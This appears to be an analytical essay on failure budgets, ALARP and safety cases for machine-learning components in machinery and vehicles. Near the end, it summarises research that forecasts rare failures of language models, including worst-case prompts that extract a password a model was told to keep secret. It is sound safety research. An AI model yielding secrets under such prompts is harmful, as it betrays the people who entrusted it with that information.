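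By the same reasoning, 2% is 3.5 standard deviations below the median, and a normal distribution would put one garment in 4,300 below it. Class F allows one dangerous reading in 400 million. The comparison is rough, since reflectance is probably not normally distributed and the survey found no garment below 4%. Still, moving from class D to class F makes the limit on dangerous readings a hundred times stricter without extending the range to darker garments. IEC notes that engineers do not usually rate such ranges the way they rate random hardware failures, and cites standards that use a 95th percentile for the largest body size.

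A full international standard is due to replace the 2019 specification. National committees finished voting on the draft on 1 May 2026. The draft, whose Slovenian edition is IEC's *Varnost strojev* (2026), keeps a table of minimum probabilities. Its list of significant changes includes radiation hazards, security and simulation models, but not estimating a spread from limited data.

### A vehicle that reads hand signals

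Automated guided vehicles already carry materials around factories, and their safety does not depend on AI. They are less flexible than a forklift with a driver, who watches where people are walking, makes eye contact and notices when somebody waves the forklift through. A vehicle could imitate a cautious driver if a learned component recognised that a person had seen it and was giving way. The dangerous failure is a false detection, because the vehicle may then drive towards a person who is not expecting it.

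How rare must this failure be? There are several established ways to set a limit:

- Minimum endogenous mortality: the machine must not add significantly to the risk of death that people already face. This usually leads to very low failure rates.
- *Globalement au moins aussi bon*, French for "at least as good overall": the machine must be as safe as comparable existing technology. Few existing machines read gestures, so there is little to compare it with.
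- Positive risk balance: the machine must cause less harm than the people who currently do the job. For the vehicle, the comparison is with forklift drivers, which may allow a less demanding limit.

Suppose a comparison with drivers gives a limit of one false detection in 10,000 encounters in which nobody signals. The safety case then contains two separate claims. The first is that the component meets this limit, and the second is that the remaining risk is as low as reasonably practicable (ALARP), meaning that the engineers have taken every further safety measure whose benefit justifies its cost.

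Only a test on fresh, representative data can support the claim that the component meets the target, because good training data and careful design do not show what error rate resulted. The engineers also choose how small the chance of wrongly confirming this claim must be. If they choose one in 10,000, the component must complete about 92,000 independent encounters without a false detection.

The ALARP claim rests on work done before the test. The engineers try more data, other network designs and other training settings, and measure the effect of each on a separate validation set. They stop when further effort brings too little improvement. After the vehicle enters service, they collect data for later versions and look for conditions, such as poor lighting, in which the component is unreliable. Defining the task and its operating conditions supports both claims, as does monitoring in service,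 because the test result no longer applies if the conditions change.

Keeping the claims apart avoids a problem in other safety cases for learned components. *The need for systematic approaches in risk assessment of safety-critical AI-applications* (Wolny, Vock and colleagues, 2025) describes this problem in connection with AMLAS, a widely used set of argument patterns, where engineers break down "sufficiently safe" into claims such as sufficiently good training data and a sufficiently correct model. How good the data must be depends on how the model performs, so nobody can judge one claim without the other. With a numerical target, the test shows whether the total error is small enough, however it divides between model and data.

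The division matters for ALARP because the engineers have to decide what to improve. They could train the component on half of the data and then on all of it. If false detections on the validation set fall from 0.4% to 0.3%, more data will probably help further. If they stay at 0.4%, the engineers should look first at the model or the camera. They can make this comparison without giving training-sample error its own line in the budget.

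### What ALARP adds when the test is too small

ALARP answers one of the older objections to failure budgets, that they make known faults acceptable. Suppose the component makes one false detection in 20,000 encounters, half the permitted rate, and most of its false detections occur when a worker waves to a colleague behind the vehicle. Under ALARP, the engineers still have to correct this fault if a few hundred more training images would fix it.

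Suppose the engineers can collect only 5,000 test encounters and the component makes no false detection in any of them. At the chosen level of confidence, this shows only that the rate is below about one in 540, far short of the target. The ALARP claim may still be sound, and an assessor can examine which measures the engineers tried, what each achieved and why they stopped. The claim also requires the engineers to keep reducing the risk even when no test is large enough to measure the improvement.

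It cannot replace the missing evidence, though. ALARP applies only to risks below an upper limit of tolerability, and a component can be as good as current technology allows and still be too dangerous. A program that misreads one stop sign in 200 might be the best available, but it should not drive a car on its own. If the target remains unproven, the vehicle should keep its conventional protection and use the learned component only where a false detection cannot injure anyone.

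The stopping rule is also open to abuse. A search through training settings can stop producing improvements because the model is close to its best, or because neither the training set nor the validation set contains a gloved hand. An assessor would need to know which reason applies. Engineers have little evidence so far about which safety measures work best for learned components. The cost of a measure depends partly on the manufacturer's own estimate, so a firm with a tight budget could stop early and call the remaining risk reasonable.

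### What regulators require and what is missing

Wolny and colleagues, from Germany's occupational safety institute, its Federal Network Agency and the research institute Fraunhofer IESE, examine what the law would require of a machine safety component that uses AI to detect people. The EU's Machinery Regulation and AI Act both cover such a component, and whether the strictest duties apply can depend on how far standards committees have progressed.

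The Machinery Regulation requires an independent assessment of safety components with "self-evolving behaviour". Wolny and colleagues take this to mean systems that keep learning in use, which excludes a detector whose training has ended. Such a detector may still need an independent assessment if no harmonised standard (one written to support the law) exists for it. Under the AI Act as it stood in 2025, a safety component that needs an independent assessment counts as high-risk. Two identical detectors could therefore be subject to different requirements if a harmonised standard was published between their launches.

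A high-risk system needs risk management throughout its life, controls on data quality, documentation, human oversight, and adequate accuracy and robustness. The manufacturer must also judge that the remaining risk is acceptable. The laws don't set a failure rate for any of these duties, because they state general aims and leave technical details, including any thresholds, to standards.

Wolny and colleagues find that neither law gives a structured argument for why a machine that meets all the requirements would be safe. The European Commission's requests to the standards bodies also do not specify how detailed the standards must be. Safety cases could connect the legal aims with test results, but the main machinery standards do not call for them, and researchers have not published a detailed one for AI in machinery. Wolny and colleagues concede that there is little empirical evidence that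 safety cases work. They propose that engineers and researchers develop a public example together and look for flaws in it.

Their selection of relevant standards omits IEC TS 62998, even though it gives numerical limits for this kind of sensor. A manufacturer could use those limits as the target in a safety case and use the ALARP claim to cover what they leave out, such as kneeling workers and very dark clothes.

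When engineers cannot demonstrate a target in advance, Wolny and colleagues suggest introducing the machines gradually, starting with a few under human supervision and adding more as the evidence grows. For the gesture reader, ten supervised vehicles that each had 200 encounters a day without a signal would complete 92,000 in only about seven weeks. But if they all worked in one factory, the same few dozen employees would account for nearly all the encounters, so the encounters would be far from independent.

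## Robots and road vehicles: estimating the failure rate of a finished component

Many engineers would say that a failure budget doesn't need to distinguish model-level error from training-sample error. The model no longer changes once training has stopped, and missing a pedestrian is equally serious whether the designers chose a poor network or trained a good one on too few images. On this view, the budget needs only the component's failure probability in use and an allowance for test uncertainty. Much of the research on robots and road vehicles takes this approach.

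### The case for testing only the frozen model

Testing a finished component requires no theory of how models learn. Engineers can use the same method to test a neural network, a fitted straight line or a component whose supplier keeps the training data secret. Testing also takes far fewer examples than proving a bound on the failure rate from the training data.

Retesting a failed model on the same cases raises the chance that a version will eventually pass by luck. Suppose the tank's classifier must detect 1,000 dangerous pressure rises without a miss to support its allowance of 0.003. A classifier exactly at that limit passes one time in twenty. If the engineers retrain after every failure and repeat the same 1,000 cases, and twenty successive versions are all at the limit, there is about a 64% chance that at least one passes, assuming their results are independent. Requiring about 2,000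 flawless cases would bring that chance back to 5%, but only if the engineers learn nothing from the test except whether the model passed. If they add the missed cases to the training data, they need new test cases.

A failed test also doesn't show whether the engineers should record more pressure rises or choose a better network.

### From cells to a misclassification probability

The method that Zhao and colleagues tried on the Siemens contest data is an attempt to learn more from a frozen model than a plain test reveals. *Reliability Assessment and Safety Arguments for Machine Learning Components in System Assurance*, by Dong, Zhao, Huang and colleagues, sets it out in full and applies it to two robots. For inputs with only a few dimensions, it has four steps:

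1. Divide the space of possible inputs into cells smaller than the shortest distance between two recorded inputs with different labels, so that every input in a cell should have the same correct label.
2. Estimate how often an input will fall in each cell. The engineers place a smooth bump over every recorded input and add the bumps together, a technique called kernel density estimation. The height of the resulting surface at the centre of a cell, multiplied by the cell's size, gives the cell's weight in the operating profile.
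3. Estimate the model's error in each cell by drawing random points there and counting wrong answers. If a cell contains recorded inputs with different labels, the engineers cautiously set its error to 1.
4. Multiply each cell's weight $\text{Op}_i$ by its error $\lambda_i$ and add up the products.

The result is the probability that the model misclassifies the next input:

$$\lambda=\sum_{i=1}^{m}\text{Op}_i\,\lambda_i$$

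If an input space had only two cells, one with 90% of the inputs and an error of 0.1% and the other with 10% of the inputs and an error of 5%, the misclassification probability would be 0.0009 + 0.005 = 0.0059, with most of it coming from the rare cell.

Both factors are estimates, so each has a variance. To find the variance of the weights, the engineers resample the recorded inputs and repeat the second step many times. If all the estimates are independent, the variance of the total is

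$$\text{Var}(\lambda)=\sum_{i=1}^{m}\Big(\lambda_i^2\,\text{Var}(\text{Op}_i)+\text{Op}_i^2\,\text{Var}(\lambda_i)+\text{Var}(\text{Op}_i)\,\text{Var}(\lambda_i)\Big)$$

The upper limit at 97.5% confidence is the estimate plus 1.96 times the square root of this variance.

Dong and colleagues concede that the independence assumption is hard to justify and say they make it mainly to keep the mathematics manageable. It is clearly false in the contest example, where the bumps had a standard deviation of 0.2, the width of 50 cells, so one recorded point affects the weights of thousands of cells. Errors in neighbouring weights therefore rise and fall together instead of cancelling out, and the formula understates the uncertainty in the total.

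### Why images need a different version

Each of the underwater vehicle's camera images has 256 × 256 pixels in three colours, or 196,608 numbers. Splitting the range of each number in half would create more than 10⁵⁹⁰⁰⁰ cells, which is too many to visit, and almost all of them would be empty.

Dong and colleagues therefore train a second network, a variational autoencoder, to compress each image into eight numbers that preserve its main features. They estimate the operating profile in this smaller space. They then turn each compressed image back into a clean picture and test a small region around it, in which every pixel value may vary slightly. Errors inside a region can be extremely rare, so they estimate the probability of error in stages. A chance of one in a million, for instance, becomes six successive chances of one in ten. Finally, they pick $k$ regions at random and average their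 errors, giving more weight to regions where the estimated profile is denser.

This last step seems to count the operating profile twice. The regions surround recorded images, which the method assumes occur in the same proportions as in real use. Common kinds of image are therefore already common among the $k$ regions, and an ordinary average would be correct. In the two-cell example, the additional weighting would reduce the estimate from 0.0059 to 0.0016, because it almost removes the rare cell where most failures occur. The researchers also computed the ordinary average, but only for comparison, and they assumed it ignored the operating profile.

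On standard image collections, their estimates differ greatly from plain test results:

| Network | Errors on test images | Estimated misclassification probability |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Handwritten digits (MNIST), normal training | 2.4% | 0.05% |
| Handwritten digits (MNIST), adversarial training | 2.1% | 0.02% |
| Small colour photographs (CIFAR-10), normal training | 8.5% | 31.5% |
| Small colour photographs (CIFAR-10), adversarial training | 16.3% | 9.7% |

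Adversarial training means training a network on images altered slightly to mislead it. For the photographs, the normally trained network does better than the adversarially trained one on the plain test but worse under the reliability model.

The disagreement depends on what counts as a realistic input. The reliability model assumes that all variations within a region are equally likely, and in the photographs each pixel could change by up to a tenth of its range. If the camera produces such noise, the normally trained network is a poor choice, but if it doesn't, most of the 31.5% consists of failures that will never happen. A test on fresh images from the real camera would settle the question, because they contain whatever noise it produces. For the digits, an estimate 50 times below the measured error cannot be right for inputs like the test images. Double weighting probably contributes,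 as does the use of clean reconstructions, which may leave out the untidy digits that the network gets wrong.

The number of test cases needed depends on the failure limit and the required confidence, not on how many different images could exist. Dong and colleagues therefore misunderstood sampling when they rejected plain testing partly because there are so many possible images. Their method can still save effort, since one labelled image yields thousands of slightly altered ones without further labelling, but only if the alterations resemble what happens in use.

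### An underwater vehicle and a ground vehicle

The main case study is a simulated underwater vehicle that inspects equipment such as pipelines and wind farm cables. Its object detector, YOLOv3, has to recognise six kinds of object, including a pipe, an oil barrel and the cage where the vehicle docks. The researchers simulated the mission in a copy of their laboratory's wave tank and collected the training images in a larger simulated pool.

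The researchers began with a hazard and operability study, in which specialists examine the data passing between a system's parts and ask what would happen if a value were wrong, missing or late. If the detector mislabels an object, the vehicle may plan a bad path and come too close to the equipment. The researchers made this sequence one branch of a fault tree whose top event is the loss of a safe distance. A tolerable probability for the top event would then determine the detector's share of the failure budget.

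Dong and colleagues suggest that the vehicle should do at least as well as human divers or the operators of remotely controlled vehicles, but they found too little data on how often people fail at this work to set an overall failure limit, and they urge the industry to collect more. Suppose the data showed that operators fail to keep a safe distance on one mission in 200. If half of that failure rate were allotted to misclassification and the vehicle passed six objects on each mission, the detector could mislabel at most one object in 2,400, assuming that every wrong label leads to a loss of safe distance. Correctly classifying about 7,200 objects without an error would support that limit at 95% confidence. A simulator could easily supply that many, but the result would apply only to simulated objects.

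Counting sightings also avoids treating video frames as independent. In their safety argument, Dong and colleagues count only the frame in which an object first comes into view. This is sensible, but it leaves out what happens in later frames. The argument would also have to cover whether the detector locates the object correctly, reacts in time and keeps track of it, but they leave these questions for future work.

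The second vehicle was real, a small wheeled robot called Jackal that had to recognise five traffic signs. On both vehicles, the estimates stabilised as the researchers sampled more regions. Adversarial training lowered the underwater vehicle's estimated misclassification probability, but its average precision, a score that combines missed and false detections, also fell from 0.92 to 0.85. On the ground vehicle, average precision fell from 0.99 to 0.80, and the researchers concluded that this loss may have made the robot less reliable. For one-way signs, it fell from 0.99 to 0.52.

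Comparing training and test scores can suggest whether more data would help, which a failure probability alone cannot. The adversarially trained ground vehicle scored 0.81 on its training images, almost the same as on the test images, so more images of the same kind would probably not have helped much. The training method or the network more likely limited its score. The adversarially trained network for colour photographs made errors on 0.1% of its training images but 16.3% of its test images, which suggests that more data might help. The gap between the two scores isn't the training-sample error itself, but it is easy to compute and helps engineers decide what to try first.

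Dong and colleagues acknowledge that, with sparse data, they do not know how to learn the operating profile of high-dimensional inputs accurately, how to label regions that contain no recorded image, or how inputs vary within a region. For images, their calculation includes only the uncertainty from sampling a limited number of regions, and omits the uncertainty in the profile and in each region's error. They doubt that any equally rigorous method makes weaker assumptions, but a plain test on fresh, representative, labelled images does, since it needs neither a division into regions nor an estimated profile. However, someone must collect and label the images.

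### Expressing doubt about a test result

Road traffic and its surroundings vary so much that engineers still disagree about whether anyone can argue convincingly that camera-based obstacle detection is safe (Burton and Herd, 2023). A pedestrian detector that is 99% accurate on a benchmark may do much worse on the road if the benchmark leaves out common conditions. In *Uncertainty-Aware Evaluation of Quantitative ML Safety Requirements*, Burton, Herd and Zacchi (2024) use subjective logic to judge how much confidence such benchmark results deserve when engineers compare them with a safety requirement.

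In subjective logic, an opinion about a claim divides one unit of belief into belief that the claim is true, belief that it is false, and uncertainty. After $r$ successes and $s$ failures in a test, the three parts are

$$b=\frac{r}{r+s+2},\qquad d=\frac{s}{r+s+2},\qquad u=\frac{2}{r+s+2}$$

The uncertainty shrinks as the evidence grows. Each opinion corresponds to a beta distribution for the true success rate, and engineers can get a cautious lower limit on that rate from the distribution.

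*Can you trust your ML metrics?* (Herd and Burton, 2024) works through an example in which a car must recognise construction signs on a motorway so that it can hand control back to the driver. The network found 470 of the 480 construction signs in the test images, a recall of 98%. The corresponding opinion is 0.975 belief, 0.021 disbelief and 0.004 uncertainty. Herd and Burton then discount this opinion to account for doubts about the evidence. If $b_t$ is the belief that the evidence is trustworthy, the original belief $b$ becomes $b_t b$, the original disbelief $d$ becomes $b_t d$, and the remainder is uncertainty.

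They apply one discount for calibration, which is how well the network's stated confidence matches its actual success rate. Another is for coverage, the share of listed combinations of conditions, such as fog at night on a wet road, that occur in the data. The effect is the same as shrinking the test:

| Doubts included | Lower limit on recall | Equivalent number of test images |
| --- | --- | --- |
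| Small number of test images | 95.6% | 480 |
| The same, plus calibration | 94% | 227 |
| The same, plus 99% coverage | 91% | 105 |
| The same, plus 90% coverage | 70% | 17 |

Herd and Burton describe these as limits of 95% intervals, but the numbers match 99% intervals. At 95%, the first limit would be 96.2%.

The discount for calibration is hard to justify because, for a frozen model, it counts the same problem twice. Herd and Burton argue that poor calibration can cause misclassifications and so distort the measured recall, but any construction sign the network missed in the test for that reason is already among the ten misses.

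Coverage is a legitimate concern because a test cannot reveal failures in conditions it leaves out, but the size of the discount is arbitrary. If the missing conditions made up 10% of real encounters and the network missed every sign in them, recall would still be about 87% or better, above the 70% in the table. If they made up half of all encounters, recall could be below 50%. Coverage counts combinations of conditions but ignores how often they occur, so it cannot distinguish these cases. Herd and Burton acknowledge that their distributions measure subjective trust and that someone still has to check how well they match real statistical uncertainty. The method is useful for listing doubts and seeing which matters most, but the 70% should not be used in a failure budget.

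### A stop-sign detector under ISO/PAS 8800

ISO/PAS 8800 is an international specification for AI safety in road vehicles. *Use case application of PD ISO/PAS 8800 for machine learning (ML) components* (Hawkins, 2025), a worked example for BSI, applies it to a road-sign detector. The example covers errors caused by the learned component's own limitations and leaves hardware faults to the existing car standards.

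The budget starts with the number of stop signs that a vehicle may miss per 1,000 miles, which Hawkins leaves unspecified. Dividing that number by the number of stop signs the vehicle meets over the same distance gives the allowed chance of missing any one sign. The engineers use this chance, the frame rate and the braking distance to set requirements for the component. It must detect a stop sign in 95% of the frames taken within 80 metres of one, and place it within 1.2 metres of its true position. Another requirement sets a 99% per-frame threshold for false detections. Read literally, it forbids only false detections with a probability above 99%, but Hawkins presumably means that the detector must be right in at least 99% of frames without a sign.

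These requirements then become a single target for the network, a mean average precision of at least 0.90. The network must also reach that score across specified conditions of rain, fog, glare, light level, and hidden or damaged signs.

The chain loses its connection with the original budget. A detector that misses each stop sign in 5% of frames and one that never detects one sign in twenty can both meet the 95% requirement, but only the second is certain to make the vehicle drive past stop signs. The precision score adds another difficulty because it combines missed signs, false signs and badly placed boxes. Hawkins requires the engineers to justify the claim that 0.90 satisfies all the requirements above it. This is probably the hardest part of the safety case, and the example does not show how to do it.

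The training data have their own requirements rather than a share of the failure rate. The images must be relevant to the vehicle and its roads, accurately labelled, balanced between types of sign, and complete, meaning they include every feasible combination of the listed conditions. The example's roughly 52,000 images came from German roads, so the engineers removed signs that British drivers never see. They also added synthetic images of heavy rain because there were too few.

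Completeness is hard to achieve because the listed conditions have 1,728 possible combinations and the data contain 43 types of sign. One image of each type in each combination would take about 74,000 images, more than the whole collection. Some combinations are impossible and the engineers merged some rare types, but most of the remaining cases would still have very few examples.

For verification, people outside the development team prepare a separate set of images with additional extreme cases, such as partly hidden signs in fog and low light. This set is good for finding weaknesses but poor for estimating a failure rate, because hard cases are more common in it than on the road. The chosen network kept its score above 0.90 up to a haze level of 0.5 on the testers' scale for artificial fog. The aim was to show that the network sees stop signs in fog at least as well as a competent driver,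 which would require testing drivers in the same haze.

### A lane detector with an hourly budget

*A Case Study on Defining Traceable Machine Learning Safety Requirements* (Shahbeigi, Hawkins and colleagues, 2025) starts from the requirement that a car keeping itself in the centre of a motorway lane must leave its safe area less than once in 100 million hours. Perception is allotted a little under half of this failure rate, 4.7 × 10⁻⁹ failures per hour. It fails if its estimate of the car's sideways position is off by more than 0.66 metres for more than 143 consecutive frames.

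If errors in successive frames were independent, the lane detector could be wrong in 86% of frames and the chance of 143 errors in a row would still be below the researchers' limit of 6 × 10⁻¹⁰. The researchers rightly reject independence and assume that errors tend to persist, with a probability that grows by 5% from frame to frame. From this they derive a maximum error rate of 2.7% per frame. The derivation does not work as described, because growth of 5% per frame over 143 frames multiplies a probability by about 1,000, which would take 2.7% far beyond the limit. They then relax the requirement to an accuracy of 88.9%, or an error rate of 11.1%, arguing that other parts of the car provide protection. The hourly budget therefore gives little support to the final figure.

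Shahbeigi and colleagues also argue that some errors should have no failure budget. A blind spot caused by a gap in the data can make the detector certain to fail for as long as the condition lasts, so they want developers to eliminate such failures before release. Developers would have to repeat the safety process after any failure that testers can reproduce. No useful detector could meet this rule if it were applied literally, because a frozen model repeats every error when testers replay the same frame. The rule makes sense for errors that last long enough to move the car out of its lane, although even then developers can eliminate only the blind spots they find.

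### Extrapolating from near misses

A test without failures still contains information about how close the model came to failing. Erik Jones and colleagues use this to forecast rare failures of language models. They give each test input a risk score, take the ten highest, and plot the logarithm of the share of inputs above each score. If the points lie roughly on a straight line, they extend it to estimate the highest score among many more inputs.

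Suppose a person's score measures how close a pedestrian detector came to missing them, and a miss occurs at a score of 7. In a test of 1,000 people, one in 100 scores above 3 and one in 1,000 above 4. If each additional point continues to make scores ten times rarer, one in 10,000 people will score above 5 and one in a million above 7. Without this extrapolation, a test of 1,000 people with no misses supports an upper limit of only three in 1,000 on the miss rate.

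The extension assumes that the unseen failures are more extreme versions of the near misses. Suppose one person in 5,000 rides a mobility scooter and the detector misses all of them. The test has an 82% chance of including no scooter riders, in which case the forecast is 200 times too low.

In *Training ML Models with Predictable Failures*, Schwarzer and Niekum (2026) analyse when this happens. They find that random variation in the highest scores affects the fitted line in a way that usually makes the forecast too high, which is the safe direction. The forecast becomes too low when the test set misses a rare and severe kind of failure that appears in use. In one of their experiments, a program had to cross a grid while avoiding traps. Layouts full of traps made up 0.15% of the total, so a test set of about 100 layouts usually contained none, while a deployment of about 2,000 contained three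 on average.

The researchers propose training the model further to make its failures easier to forecast. In another experiment, where a small language model had to keep a password secret, this training reduced the squared error of the forecast for the worst prompt about 60-fold, compared with less than 20-fold for ordinary safety training. On the grid, the two kinds of training performed about equally until the researchers also corrected the forecasts statistically, and then the new method did better.

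A model can become more predictable without becoming safer. In an illustrative run with the password, the forecast chance of disclosure for the worst prompt was 35% before training, while the true chance was 93%. After training, both were about 98%, so the forecast had become accurate partly because the model had become worse. In the main experiments, Schwarzer and Niekum prevented this by blocking changes that would raise the risk on any task.

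The further training also uses examples that include the rare failures. For the pedestrian detector, someone would first have to think of mobility scooters and collect images of them, much as the railway researchers needed a database that already contained the obstacles their detector might not recognise. With those images, the engineers could simply train the detector to recognise scooters, then would have to test it again.
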